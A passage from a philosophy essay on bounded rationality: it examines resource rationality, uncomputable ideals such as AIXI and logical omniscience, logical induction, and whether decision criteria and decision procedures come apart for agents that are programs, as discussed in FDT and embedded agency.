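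Lieder and Griffiths reply that people have different kinds of limits, since having little time differs from having a small memory. They think researchers should measure the limits independently, or test a model on behaviour it wasn't built to explain. For example, a psychologist who concludes from $1 rounds that samples cost 5 cents has to predict that people will take nine samples when the prize is $10. The reply is fair, but they admit that in practice researchers often have to estimate costs from the behaviour they are trying to explain.

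The same difficulty affects the list of strategies. Suppose each sample costs 2 cents. If the player has to fix the number of samples in advance, one is better than three, because it leaves her with an average of 56 cents rather than 55.4. But if she can stop as soon as two samples agree, she will choose as well as with three and need only 2.42 on average, which leaves her with 56.5 cents. So whether deciding from one sample is resource-rational depends on whether she can stop early, and we can't tell that from her habit of taking one sample.

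### Could anything find the best strategy?

Lieder and Griffiths leave Conlisk's problem, how much to think about a decision, to evolution and learning. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, argue that this only moves the difficulty, because finding good heuristics is itself *intractable*. That means that no method can reliably do it without the time required growing astronomically as the problem gets bigger. (Like most such results, this rests on an unproved assumption that nearly all computer scientists accept.)

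Their proof uses a puzzle that computer scientists already know to be intractable. The puzzle is to choose teams from a list of possible teams of three so that everyone is in exactly one. Rich and colleagues show how to turn any such puzzle quickly into an imaginary environment, where finding a set of heuristics that does well enough without using too many resources would solve the puzzle. If evolution could reliably find good heuristics in every environment, there would be a quick way to solve every such puzzle. The result holds even though mutation and selection are random, and even if the heuristics only have to be good enough. By contrast, an agent who maximises expected utility by checking every option would be easy to evolve, because her program is short, but she couldn't finish running it.

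Van Rooij and Kwisthout argue that psychologists still need a tractable explanation even if they claim only that people behave *as if* something had solved the problem. They argue that this holds for each of the five most sensible readings of "as if".

The proof concerns every possible environment, however, and people have had to cope with only one world. Rich and colleagues themselves suggest that this world may be "friendly", in that it tends to present solvable tasks. Lieder and Griffiths also don't claim that people are perfectly resource-rational, since the processes that adapt people's heuristics have limits too. That seems reasonable, but they still need to explain how evolution and learning bring people as close to it as they do.

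The objection weakens one of the attractions of resource rationality, but it does not show that resource rationality is the wrong standard, just as the regress did not show this about bounded optimality. Lieder and Griffiths say that bounded optimality is attainable by definition, since the machine could run the optimal program. But a person may have no feasible way of discovering a strategy that they could carry out. The psychologist has a similar problem at step 3. So far, researchers have found resource-rational strategies mainly for simple laboratory tasks whose structure they know completely.

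### Rational thinking and mistaken conclusions

The woman on the mountain was right to stop after three adjustments, but it doesn't follow that she is rational to believe that water boils there at 72°C. That would follow if the Inheritance Principle applied to beliefs as well as to acts.

The philosopher David Thorstad separates the two questions in *Inquiry Under Bounds* (2024). He follows Simon in making processes of inquiry, rather than the attitudes they lead to, the main subject of a theory of bounded rationality, and he assesses those processes by their consequences. On this approach, it can be rational to stop thinking while one's belief is still irrational.

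I think this is right about beliefs. A colleague with the same evidence and more time might make five adjustments and arrive at 69°C. The first woman's lack of time is not evidence about the boiling point of water, so it can't make 72°C as well supported as 69°C. If she knows that she usually stops adjusting too soon, she can also believe, with almost no extra thought, that the true figure is probably somewhat lower.

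Acts are harder to assess, because an agent often has to act before she has finished thinking. On three rounds in ten, the lever player who takes one sample pulls the right-hand lever, which pays $0.30 on average instead of $0.70. Lieder and Griffiths say their standard applies to mental mechanisms, not behaviour, and that a few bad decisions can't show that a better mechanism was available. This defends the player's way of choosing, but it doesn't make it rational to pull the right-hand lever.

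One could say of her, as Parfit says of Kate, that she acts irrationally from a disposition it would be irrational to lose. But Kate believes she would be happier if she stopped working for the evening. The lever player doesn't know she has picked the worse lever, and finding out wouldn't be worth the effort. It seems harsh to call her irrational, though she has still made a mistake by the standard of expected utility, given the odds her experience supports. If someone told her the odds for free and she kept pulling the worse lever, she would not have that excuse.

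## Whether uncomputable ideals bind limited agents

The lever player could have met the standard of expected utility by counting her past rounds. Some ideals of rationality are much more demanding, and require choices that no program could always find, however long it ran. One argument that such an ideal can't be the standard for people or computers goes like this:

1. The ideal requires a particular choice in each of infinitely many possible situations.
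2. No computable agent, meaning one whose choices a program could produce, can make all of these choices.
3. An agent ought to do something only if she can.
4. So the ideal doesn't state what computable agents ought to do.

In *Epistemological strata and the rules of right reason*, Cummins, Poirier and Roth treat the third premise as uncontroversial. They object to the habit of ignoring limits on time and memory when stating how people should reason.

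### Logical omniscience, Solomonoff's prior and AIXI

The most familiar ideal of this kind is *logical omniscience*, or certainty of every logical truth. The laws of probability require it, because if A implies B, a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of B as of A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Settling the Unsettled*, a review of a book by Julia Staffel, asks whether it is irrational to give an unproven theorem a probability of one half.

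Suppose a safe contains $1,000,000, and you know that its combination is the six decimal digits of π starting at the 10¹⁰⁰th place. You may try once, for $10. A logically omniscient agent would dial the digits and gain $999,990. You can't calculate them in time. If you treat the million possible combinations as equally likely, a try has an expected value of $1 − $10 = −$9, so you should not try.

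Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal for learning from experience in 1964. Imagine feeding random coin tosses, as if they were a program, into a universal computer, which is one that can run any program. The prior probability of a string of data x is the probability that the output will start with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over the programs p whose output starts with x

A program 10 bits long contributes 1/1,024, and one 20 bits long contributes about a millionth, so the prior assigns higher probability to data that short programs can produce.

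Marcus Hutter extended this to choice in 2000 with an idealised agent called AIXI. It gives every computable environment a prior weight of this kind, updates on what it observes, and picks the act with the highest expected total reward. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as a theory or definition rather than an algorithm. AIXI is still used as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents it as the basis for a formal measure of intelligence, and names the uncomputability of both AIXI and the measure as the main difficulty.

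### What no program can do

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that no program computes all of AIXI's choices, whichever universal computer defines the prior. Suppose such a program existed. Someone could then write a computable environment that contains a copy of it. The reward in this environment is 0 at each step as long as the agent does what the program would do, and 1 at every step from the agent's first departure onwards. By assumption, AIXI does what the program does, so it keeps getting 0 and learns to expect almost nothing from carrying on. But this environment has some positive weight w in the prior, and everything AIXI has observed is consistent with it, so AIXI must expect at least w from departing. Once AIXI expects less than w from carrying on, it should depart, which contradicts the assumption.

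An uncomputable ideal may still be *limit computable*, meaning that a program can keep giving provisional answers that eventually settle on the right one, though there may be no way to tell when they have settled. For example, to answer whether another program will ever stop, you can run it and say "no" until it stops and "yes" from then on. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* described AIXI's choices as limit computable, but Leike and Hutter later showed that, for some universal computers, they are not if AIXI is defined as Hutter originally defined it for an unlimited future.

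It can be very hard to establish that two acts are exactly equally good, and the original definition counts rewards only in futures that never end. Leike and Hutter remove both obstacles by accepting any act whose value is within a small margin of the best and by counting all rewards. This version is limit computable for every universal computer. If the agent already knows which computable environment she is in, a program can find nearly optimal acts outright, so the remaining difficulty comes from considering every environment at once.

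Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal of a perfect agent must be limit computable to guide practical research. This is a modest requirement, because a program whose answers settle after a trillion years would meet it.

Playing perfect chess and finding the digits that open the safe are intractable problems, not uncomputable ones, because a program could solve them given enough time. The second premise is therefore false of perfect chess. But it makes no difference to someone standing at the safe whether the program she needs would take 10⁸⁰ years or doesn't exist. If "ought implies can" excuses agents from making AIXI's choices, it should excuse them from playing perfect chess too.

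### Being able to do an act and being able to find it

You can dial any six digits, including the combination that opens the safe. But you can't open it in the way you can open your front door, because you don't know the combination.

In 1997, Frances Howard-Snyder used the more demanding sense of "can" to argue against objective consequentialism, the view that people ought to do whatever will in fact have the best consequences. In her example, as Andrić describes it, an agent can produce the best consequences only by beating Anatoly Karpov in a chess championship. The agent is physically able to make winning moves, but she doesn't know which moves they are. Howard-Snyder concluded that objective consequentialism requires people to do what they can't.

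Erik Carlson and Mozaffar Qizilbash replied mainly by distinguishing senses of "can" and "ought", and Howard-Snyder answered them in *Response to Carlson and Qizilbash* (1999). Andrić rejects Carlson's objections but still thinks objective consequentialism is compatible with "ought implies can".

The argument against uncomputable ideals has a problem on either reading of "can." If an agent can do something only when she knows which act would do it, the third premise is close to Holly Smith's demand that people be able to use a standard, and anyone who rejects that demand will reject the premise. If the act only has to be in her power, you can dial the combination even without knowing it, so the premise doesn't excuse you.

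With the weaker sense of "can", the second premise also fails for any agent with a finite life. Suppose she will face three yes-or-no choices, and an uncomputable rule determines the right answers. There are 2³ = 8 possible lists of answers. A very simple program could store any one of them, and one of those eight programs gets every choice right. For n choices there are 2ⁿ such lookup tables, more than a million when n is 20, but one of them still gets every choice right. Leike and Hutter make the same point about AIXI, whose best policy for a fixed lifespan fits in a finite table and is therefore computable.

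So although no program can make all of the ideal's choices, for any single choice, some program gets it right. An immortal agent who ran a program could object that she can't satisfy all of the ideal's requirements together, but people make only finitely many choices. A mortal agent's problem is ignorance, because nobody can tell her which table is right. The appeal to uncomputability therefore adds little to Howard-Snyder's argument.

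In one kind of case, however, unlimited computing power wouldn't help. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe an agent who can take a guaranteed $0.50 or an option that pays $1 if her own program chooses the $0.50, and nothing otherwise (the dollar amounts are illustrative). Suppose her program doesn't use chance, and she knows every logical truth, including what her program will choose. If it will choose the $0.50, the other option is worth $1, so she should take that instead. If it will choose the other option, that option is worth nothing, so she should take the $0.50. No such agent can do what the ideal requires, so "ought implies can" counts against the ideal here even in the weaker sense. A defender could let the agent toss a coin, but Oesterheld and colleagues find it implausible that rationality should require people to randomise.

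### Ideals as standards of assessment

Someone could also accept that limited agents can't meet an ideal and use it only to assess them. David Christensen argued in 2004 that coherence can be an ideal for people's beliefs even though no human could attain it. Carr develops a defence of this kind in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, which is mainly about belief but extends some of its points to choice.

Carr begins with the ordinary meaning of "ought". Kerry's library books are due at 6:00, so she ought to return them by then. But given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both claims are true, even though she can't do both, because the second takes it as fixed that she will be late. Similarly, you ought to dial the digits of π, but given that you can't work them out, you ought to walk away from the safe. Carr thinks ideal and ordinary standards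 rank the same possibilities in the same order but differ in which human limits they take as fixed.

This weakens the third premise, since the "ought" of an ideal implies little more than that the required belief or act is possible in principle. Carr also doubts that ordinary standards excuse every inability. People with the delusion that one of their own limbs belongs to someone else can't give up the belief even when they see proof, but they are still irrational to hold it.

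A critic may object that an ideal nobody meets is pointless, because careful people fall short of it just as conspiracy theorists do. Amartya Sen made a similar point about political ideals, noting that a hiker can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing which is the tallest in the world.

Carr replies that comparisons below the ideal depend partly on convention. Suppose someone infers directly from the axioms of arithmetic that every whole number is the sum of four squares. This is a theorem, so the inference is valid, yet most people would call it a lucky guess. Carr suggests, following Sinan Dogramaci, that communities recognise only a short list of valid steps because their members need rules they can share and check, and that a different list might have worked as well. Ideal standards allow every valid step, so they don't depend on such a choice.

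This is a reasonable defence of studying ideals, but it gives little help to someone at the safe. By Carr's own account, the ideal rules describe only the top of the ranking. The rule "Dial the digits" doesn't imply that a person who can't calculate them should walk away, so she needs some other standard to reach that conclusion.

### Coming closer to an ideal

Imitating an ideal in one respect can take an agent further from it overall, which is a problem for the obvious suggestion that she should come as close to the ideal as she can. A logically omniscient agent gives the correct digit a probability of 1 and every other digit 0. Someone who can't calculate the digit could copy this certainty by guessing a digit and becoming certain of it. She would then pay up to $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if her guess is right, though such tickets are worth about 10 cents on average.

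Two simple ways to measure her distance from the ideal are to add up the differences between her ten probabilities and the correct ones, or to add up the squares of those differences.

| | Sum of differences | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for every digit | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Certainty about a guess, on average | 1.8 | 1.8 |

By the first measure, guessing is on average no better than spreading her probabilities evenly, and by the second it leaves her twice as far from the ideal.

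In *Unsettled Thoughts*, Staffel (2019) argues that it is better to be less irrational because degrees of belief closer to the ideal, on a variety of distance measures, are generally more accurate and better at guiding action. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it won't. This person would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for another worth $1 if it doesn't, and so lose 20 cents whatever the weather. The nearest coherent probabilities are 50% and 50%. Moving halfway there, to 55% and 55%, reduces the certain loss to 10 cents. It also reduces inaccuracy, measured as the sum of squared differences from the truth, from 0.52 to 0.505 whether or not it rains.

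The direction she moves in matters. If she switched to 90% for rain and 25% for no rain, her total would be closer to 100% and her certain loss would fall to 15 cents, but her distance from the truth would rise to 1.37 if the day was dry.

Distance measures are therefore most useful when a person can find the nearest ideal beliefs and move straight towards them. She can do this for the weather without knowing whether it will rain. At the safe, she would have to know the digits to tell how far she was from certainty about them, so the distance is useful only to someone assessing her afterwards. Beliefs closer to the ideal also don't guarantee better acts, as with the chess player who gives up her queen but can't find the moves that should follow.

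### AIXI's dependence on a prior

Computable agents can come as close as one likes to AIXI's average score across all environments. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* with another lookup table. An agent could store AIXI's first k choices and do anything after that. Rewards far enough in the future count for almost nothing, so a large enough k makes the difference in score as small as one wants.

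But Leike and Hutter also give a reason to doubt that there is one ideal to approach. A program that is short on one universal computer may be long on another, so the prior depends on which computer is used. This matters little for Solomonoff's predictions, because changing the computer changes the number of errors by at most a constant, but it can be disastrous for AIXI.

For any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, Leike and Hutter construct a prior that gives heavy weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but never gives any reward again once the agent deviates. With this prior, AIXI can be about 99% confident that it is in that environment, so if rewards range from 0 to 1, acting is worth at most 0.01 / 1.01 ≈ 0.0099. AIXI will do nothing as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing, and it will never discover its mistake,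 because it would have to act to do so. In a game of predicting binary digits, a similar prior can keep AIXI to a policy that gets one digit in three right, although tossing a coin would get half right.

AIXI is optimal in one sense under every prior, because no other policy does better in some environment and at least as well in all the rest. But Leike and Hutter prove that this is true of every policy, since each has computable environments in which it earns more reward than its rivals. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory, dependent on the choice of universal computer. "Do what AIXI would do" is therefore a family of criteria, one for each universal computer, and they can recommend opposite acts.

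A defender could say that only some universal computers are natural, but Leike and Hutter report that one attempt to define a natural one failed, and they know of no other answer. Making the agent explore can remove the prior's influence in the long run, but the agent then has to try acts that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. Dependence on the prior seems a more serious problem for AIXI as a criterion of rightness than uncomputability, because better approximations can't settle which prior to approximate.

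### Standards that a program can meet

Other theorists have looked for standards that limited reasoners can satisfy. Ian Hacking proposed a weaker kind of coherence in 1967. As Garrabrant and colleagues explain, under proposals like his you need not be at least as sure of B as of A until you have proved that A implies B. You may then give each combination of the safe a probability of one in a million. But you have proved nothing about these digits, so the relaxed rule by itself would also let you be 90% sure that the combination is 123456.

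*Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, adds a standard for the probabilities a reasoner assigns to mathematical claims before they are proved. It treats these probabilities as prices in a market, where a ticket for a claim pays $1 if the claim is true. Very roughly, the reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader with a reasonably fast program and a limit on her losses can make unlimited profits by trading at those prices.

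Suppose there is a ticket for each decimal place of π that pays $1 if the digit is a 7, and no fast program can predict the digits. If the price stayed at 20 cents, a trader could keep selling tickets forever and gain an average of about 10 cents on each. The price must therefore approach 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist and are computable, that they learn many mathematical patterns long before they could check each case, and that their probabilities become fully coherent in the limit.

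However, these guarantees concern only the long run, so prices of 90 cents for the first billion digits would not violate the standard. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical because it wastes resources and may take an extremely long time to reach good probabilities. The algorithm also doesn't choose acts or decide what to think about. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner could achieve and no useful estimate of how much computation a task will need. Later work, such as *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), has extended the approach in other directions.

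Oesterheld and colleagues offer a standard for choices. Their agent faces a series of decisions, and each time she picks an option and estimates her reward. She also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. She is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if she meets two conditions:

- In the long run, her estimates are not on average higher than the rewards she gets.
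- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than she estimates, she keeps testing it by following its advice, and in those tests its rewards fall short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

In one of their examples, the agent can either take a known amount or bet that a remote binary digit of π is 1, winning 1 if it is and 0 otherwise. If the amount is always 0.6, following the hypothesis "take the 0.6" always earns 0.6, so she can't go on estimating that she will earn less. She can't overestimate for ever either, so she must come to earn at least 0.6 on average. If she can't predict the digits, betting earns only 0.5 on average, so she has to take the 0.6 nearly every time. If the amount is 0.4, following the hypothesis "bet on the digit and expect 0.49" earns more than 0.49 on average, so she has to learn to bet.

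A program can meet this standard by holding an auction at each decision, in which hypotheses bid the reward they predict. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and collects the actual reward, so hypotheses that predict too much run out of money. The program needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests. It learns to take the certain $0.50 in the case that defeats a logically omniscient agent.

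In repeated plays of Newcomb's problem, the agent learns to one-box. A believer in R_CDT will object that it would have got $1,000 more each time by taking both boxes. But Oesterheld and colleagues deliberately leave out what untaken options would have paid and judge hypotheses only by the rewards the agent receives.

Like logical induction, this standard constrains only the long run, so an agent with a finite life could satisfy it whatever she did. Oesterheld and colleagues think no theory could show us how best to use ten hours of computing on a given problem, or at what odds to bet on an unproved conjecture. Their standard therefore allows you to spend $10 on your one try at the safe. If you faced such safes forever and could never predict their combinations, it would require you to learn to walk away from nearly all of them.

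## Whether the distinction survives for agents identical to their algorithms

The woman who went to a clinic to become a one-boxer remained the same person after her decision procedure changed. An agent that is identical to its program cannot change in this way, because replacing the program replaces the agent. It is therefore hard to see how one standard could apply to what such an agent does and another to how it chooses.

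Writers on FDT and related theories supply most of the material for an argument that there couldn't be:

1. The agent is a program running on a machine.
2. Given its input, a program's output is fixed.
3. So on the same input, the agent could have acted differently only if it had been a different program.
4. So to ask whether its act was right is to ask whether it was the right program.
5. So a standard for acts and a standard for programs can't disagree.

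If this is correct, the Inheritance Principle is trivially true of programs, and FDT's defenders can cite a program's success as evidence that its acts are right.

### An agent inside its environment

The first step has a precedent in a theory close to FDT. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) represents the decision-maker as a computational process that may be correlated with others. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Timeless decision theory*, the theory's slogan is that agents should decide as if they were determining the output of the abstract computation they carry out.

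Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts two agents to show why choice is harder to make sense of when the agent is part of its environment. Alexei plays a video game, watching the screen and choosing the button presses that lead to the best score. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy, a robot, is part of the environment she is trying to improve and is made of the same kind of material, so what she will do is a fact about that environment. Since she will perform only one act, it isn't clear what it means for her to choose an act that is better than the rest. Demski and Garrabrant think the best current theories of rational agency mostly describe agents like Alexei. AIXI is an extreme case, because it is too powerful to be part of any environment it considers.

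Emmy's environment may also contain a second robot with the same source code and experiences. Whether she controls one robot or both depends, they say, on where she draws the boundary around herself. If the agent is the program, one agent acts in two places, but if the agent is a robot, there are two agents with the same program. The first step requires the agent to be the program, which is a natural view for software but less so for a robot that cares what happens to its own body.

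The second step is safe enough. If a program uses random numbers, one can count them as part of its input. A machine can also malfunction and fail to do what its program outputs, but one can restate the argument in terms of outputs.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not take the third step in this form. On FDT, the agent asks what would happen if her actual decision process reached a different conclusion, even though it logically can't, rather than what would happen if she used a different process. They also consider a variant in which she runs through other functions, works out how well she would do with each, and copies the best. In Newcomb's problem, this variant also requires her to imagine a logical impossibility, though less obviously. The predictor has forecast the output of her actual function, so to evaluate a substitute she would have to imagine the predictor making forecasts as if her actual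 function behaved like the substitute.

The third step needs only the weaker claim that a machine giving a different output on the same input would be running a different program, which is hard to deny. The fourth step is the problem, because many programs would have given a different output on this input, and they differ in what they do on other inputs. Assessing the act only requires comparing the outputs available on this input, while assessing the program requires comparing everything it does with everything the alternative programs would do.

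### One answer for two inputs

Suppose a machine receives two kinds of input equally often but has only one memory cell for its answer. It gives whichever answer the cell contains, A or B, to both kinds of input.

| | First input | Second input | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Always answer B | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Answer A to the first, B to the second | 10 | 6 | 8, but this needs two cells |

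The bounded-optimal program for this machine always answers A. On the second input, A earns nothing and B would earn 6, so B is the better act. The machine can answer B, since it would do so if its cell contained B, but it can't answer A to the first input and B to the second. The bounded-optimal program therefore performs the worse act half the time, so the fourth step is false.

A defender of the argument could reply that the machine can't use the difference between the inputs, so it is like someone who doesn't know which one she has received. For such a person, A is worth 5 and B is worth 3, so A is subjectively right both times. This reply has some force, but suppose the machine also prints a log that correctly records each input. Then the information is in the machine, and only the lack of a second cell stops the program from acting on it. Its position is closer to that of a clerk who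 can see which form is in front of her but could memorise only one reply than to that of the rescuers, who don't know where the miners are.

With a second cell, the gap closes. A program's average is then

V = 0.5 × (payoff of its answer to the first input) + 0.5 × (payoff of its answer to the second)

If the program can set each answer separately, and each answer affects only its own term, the sum is largest when both terms are as large as possible. The same holds for any number of inputs. The best program then performs the best act every time. (This assumes that thinking is free. More memory would not help a machine that has to use a quick rule because it is short of time.)

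### Programs that others have predicted

Memory doesn't help when a program's answer to an input affects how often it receives that input. In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the better program leaves the $1,000 when both boxes are full, because a program that would take both rarely receives that input. But once the boxes are full, taking both pays $1,000 more than taking one, however much memory the machine has.

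A believer in R_FDT will deny that there is any gap here, on the grounds that if the program had output "take both", the predictor would have foreseen this and left the box empty. The third step of the argument seems to support her, because a different act requires a different program, but it leaves open when the program would have had to be different. If it had been different all along, the predictor would have foreseen two-boxing. If it had changed only at the moment of choice, the prediction would have been the same and the agent would have been $1,000 richer. Causal decision theorists have something like the second case in mind.

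Yudkowsky and Soares object that this involves imagining an impossible situation, in which the agent acts differently but her decision function gives the same output. Schwarz denies this in *On Functional Decision Theory*, saying that when we ask what would happen if the agent took one box, we imagine that her decision function outputs one-boxing. This answers the objection as they state it, but if the predictor ran an exact copy of the agent's program, a causal decision theorist still has to imagine the program and its copy diverging just when the agent chooses. That is odd, though perhaps no odder than imagining a box to be empty when you can see that it is full. The third step doesn't favour either way of imagining a different act.

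The dispute also arises only if the prediction depends on the output of the agent's program. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to one-box, the English tend to two-box, and the predictor relies only on the agent's nationality. A different output from the agent's program would not have changed her nationality, so FDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. MacAskill thinks this deprives FDT of much of its appeal, since the intuition in favour of one-boxing didn't seem to depend on the predictor's methods. Demski replied that the agent's choice and the prediction might still be weakly connected. If a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children helps to explain her choice, then had she chosen differently, those readers might have too, and the predictor's statistics would have been slightly different.

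Demski also admitted that FDT's defenders often blur the levels of act, policy and procedure. He thinks this is justified, because the best procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should take the best acts. But this requires a theory to make the levels agree, which would be a pointless requirement if the levels were identical, since no theory could then make them disagree.

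### Programs and the functions they compute

FDT is about the function that a program computes, and many programs can compute the same function. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the post that introduced what became UDT, Wei Dai asks readers to imagine being a decision algorithm S that has received an input X and must choose an output. S should consider what would follow if it returned Y rather than Z, because "run S" doesn't answer the question of what S should be. If S returned Y, any program that uses S as a subroutine would receive Y. So would any program that uses a different subroutine, S′, that always gives the same outputs as S, even if that program contains none of S's code.

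Programs with the same outputs can differ in the resources they use. Suppose two programs always find an option worth 1, but one takes two seconds and the other takes ten, and each second reduces the value by 0.03. The first program is then worth 0.94 and the second 0.70, even though a standard for outputs ranks them equally. So even if assessing an act did amount to assessing a function, it would not amount to assessing a program. An engineer who knows which outputs are right still has to find a way to produce them with the resources available, which is the problem of choosing a decision procedure.

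It is also unclear how much of the function is being assessed. The FDT formula changes the function's output for one input at a time, although Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that ranks whole policies. Schwarz asks whether we can imagine FDT giving a different answer to one problem while holding fixed its actual answer to another. If we can't, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of choosing a different act in a different problem.

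Knowing the function alone isn't enough to answer this question. The one-cell machine with A in its cell computes the same function as a two-cell machine with A in both cells. If each answered B to the second input instead, the one-cell machine would also have to answer B to the first, losing 10 there to gain 6, while the two-cell machine would gain 6 and lose nothing. What else would have been different depends on how the program produces its outputs. In FDT, this information has to come from the agent's map of what depends on what.

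Schwarz has a more basic worry about imagining that a function gives an output it doesn't give. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians also reason from an impossible supposition, but they accept anything that follows from it, and everything follows from a contradiction. By that method, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

### Which algorithm is the machine running?

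MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a physical object is running. He describes a foreign calculator that works like ours except that it shows a minus sign where ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. If you enter 2 + 3, ours displays 5 and the foreign one displays −5. If the minus sign means the same thing there as it does here, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the result. But if people there write positive numbers with a dash, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks that there are only two physical processes, and that which algorithm each one runs depends on how we choose to interpret it.

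If it is a matter of interpretation which algorithm a physical process runs, then so is whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm, and so is what FDT recommends. This is also a problem for the collapse argument, because an agent can't be identical to its algorithm if there is no fact about which algorithm that is. MacAskill adds that most accounts of computation imply that a physical process runs very many algorithms at once. Some part of the American economy might happen to match the agent's decision function, and she would then have to imagine the economy changing with her choice of boxes.

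One of MacAskill's readers replied that it doesn't matter whether the calculators run the *same* algorithm, because their states correspond exactly. If you output "two-box" and a French simulation of you outputs "deux boîtes", you can treat these as one answer. This works well for Newcomb's problem. The predictor has to interpret the simulation's output to decide whether to fill the box, and how she interprets it is an ordinary fact about her, so the agent can't choose another interpretation.

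The reply is less effective against the example of the economy, since one can find correspondences almost anywhere with enough freedom in matching states. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account of computation must exclude such cases, and calls this one of the main obstacles to finding an account. But he thinks we need one anyway. For example, it seems to him that whether an animal is suffering depends on what its brain is computing and not on what the brain is made of. This will persuade only people who already accept that view of the mind. MacAskill's argument remains a serious objection to FDT, but it is less troubling for software than for people, because programmers can usually tell whether two computers are running copies of the same file.

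### A program that can prove what it will do

Someone assessing a program can imagine the machine running other programs instead, but a program comparing its own options faces a difficulty that Demski and Garrabrant illustrate with the *five-and-ten problem*. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should obviously take the $10. But it can read its own source code, so it may be able to work out what it will do before it has compared the options.

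EDT needs the probability of each outcome given each act, which is a problem when an agent is certain what it will do. If an agent choosing between $5 and $10 is certain that it will take the $10, then taking the $5 has a probability of zero, and calculating the probability of any outcome given that act means dividing zero by zero. Yudkowsky and Soares take EDT to ignore acts with a probability of zero, so an agent certain of taking the worse option would take it. Schwarz objects that many theorists define probabilities conditional on events with a probability of zero, and that an undefined value needn't count as lower than every number.

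A little uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a choice between $1 and $100, with a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make the agent do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done, in which case the agent will need a $1,000 check-up. Suppose the agent believes that it almost always takes the $1. It will then think that if it takes the $100, a cosmic ray has almost certainly struck, so it can expect to end up with $100 − $1,000 = −$900. So on EDT it should take the $1, which makes its belief about itself true.

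Demski and Garrabrant's own example uses proofs instead of probabilities. Their agent spends a long time searching for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Surprisingly, if it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

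1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Then the agent will find the proof and take the $5.
3. So the first half of P is true, because the agent gets $5.
4. The second half is also true, because in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this too.
6. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, if one can prove that P is true if it is provable, one can prove P.
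7. So P is provable, and the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. Thinking longer doesn't help, because the agent goes wrong only if it thinks long enough to find the proof. They also consider an agent that acts on any proof about what its options lead to, and point out that its choice depends on the order of its search.

Everything the agent proves is true, but the proof gives it no good reason to take the $5, because a program that took the $10 would get $10. The criterion is therefore easy to apply from outside, but a program that tries to apply it to itself through such a proof gets the wrong answer. Here the gap between criterion and procedure arises because the agent is a program that can reason about its own code.

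CDT seems to avoid the problem, because the *do* operator sets the act directly, whatever the agent believes it will do. In his comments on MacAskill's critique, Demski argued that CDT must eventually face it too. He reasoned that physics is mathematics, so questions about what would happen if the agent acted differently are questions about mathematical falsehoods. A reader replied that one can describe a physical system mathematically and still ask what would follow if its state suddenly changed, and Demski withdrew the argument. He also pointed to a simplified version of UDT in which an agent that can in fact do only one thing still has a well-defined set of possibilities to compare, based on what it can prove.

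### Whether a program chooses anything

One might object that it makes no sense to hold a program to any standard of choice, because it didn't write its own code. If the code makes it take both boxes, the programmer is responsible, and telling the program to take one is like telling a calculator to add differently.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it is one thing to say that agents have no say in which procedure they use, and quite another to say that they have no say in what they do. A program that deliberates goes through its options, works out what each would lead to, and outputs the best one. That *is* its code running. The output was fixed in advance, but only because the code makes this comparison, and with different payoffs the output might have been different. A program that skipped the comparison because its output was already fixed would be like someone who refuses to add 6288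 and 1048 because the sum already has a value. One of Schwarz's readers quotes Soares as saying that the point of writing such an algorithm is that "it is contradictory for the algorithm to output a suboptimal action". (In the five-and-ten problem, the agent makes the *better* act contradictory.)

I think this is a good answer, but it counts against the collapse argument. A program chooses its output by deliberating, but the programmer chose its code, or the program did if it can rewrite its code. These are different decisions with different options, and one criterion can give different verdicts on them. Under R_CDT, for example, it is right to build a one-boxing machine, but the machine's choice to one-box is a mistake.

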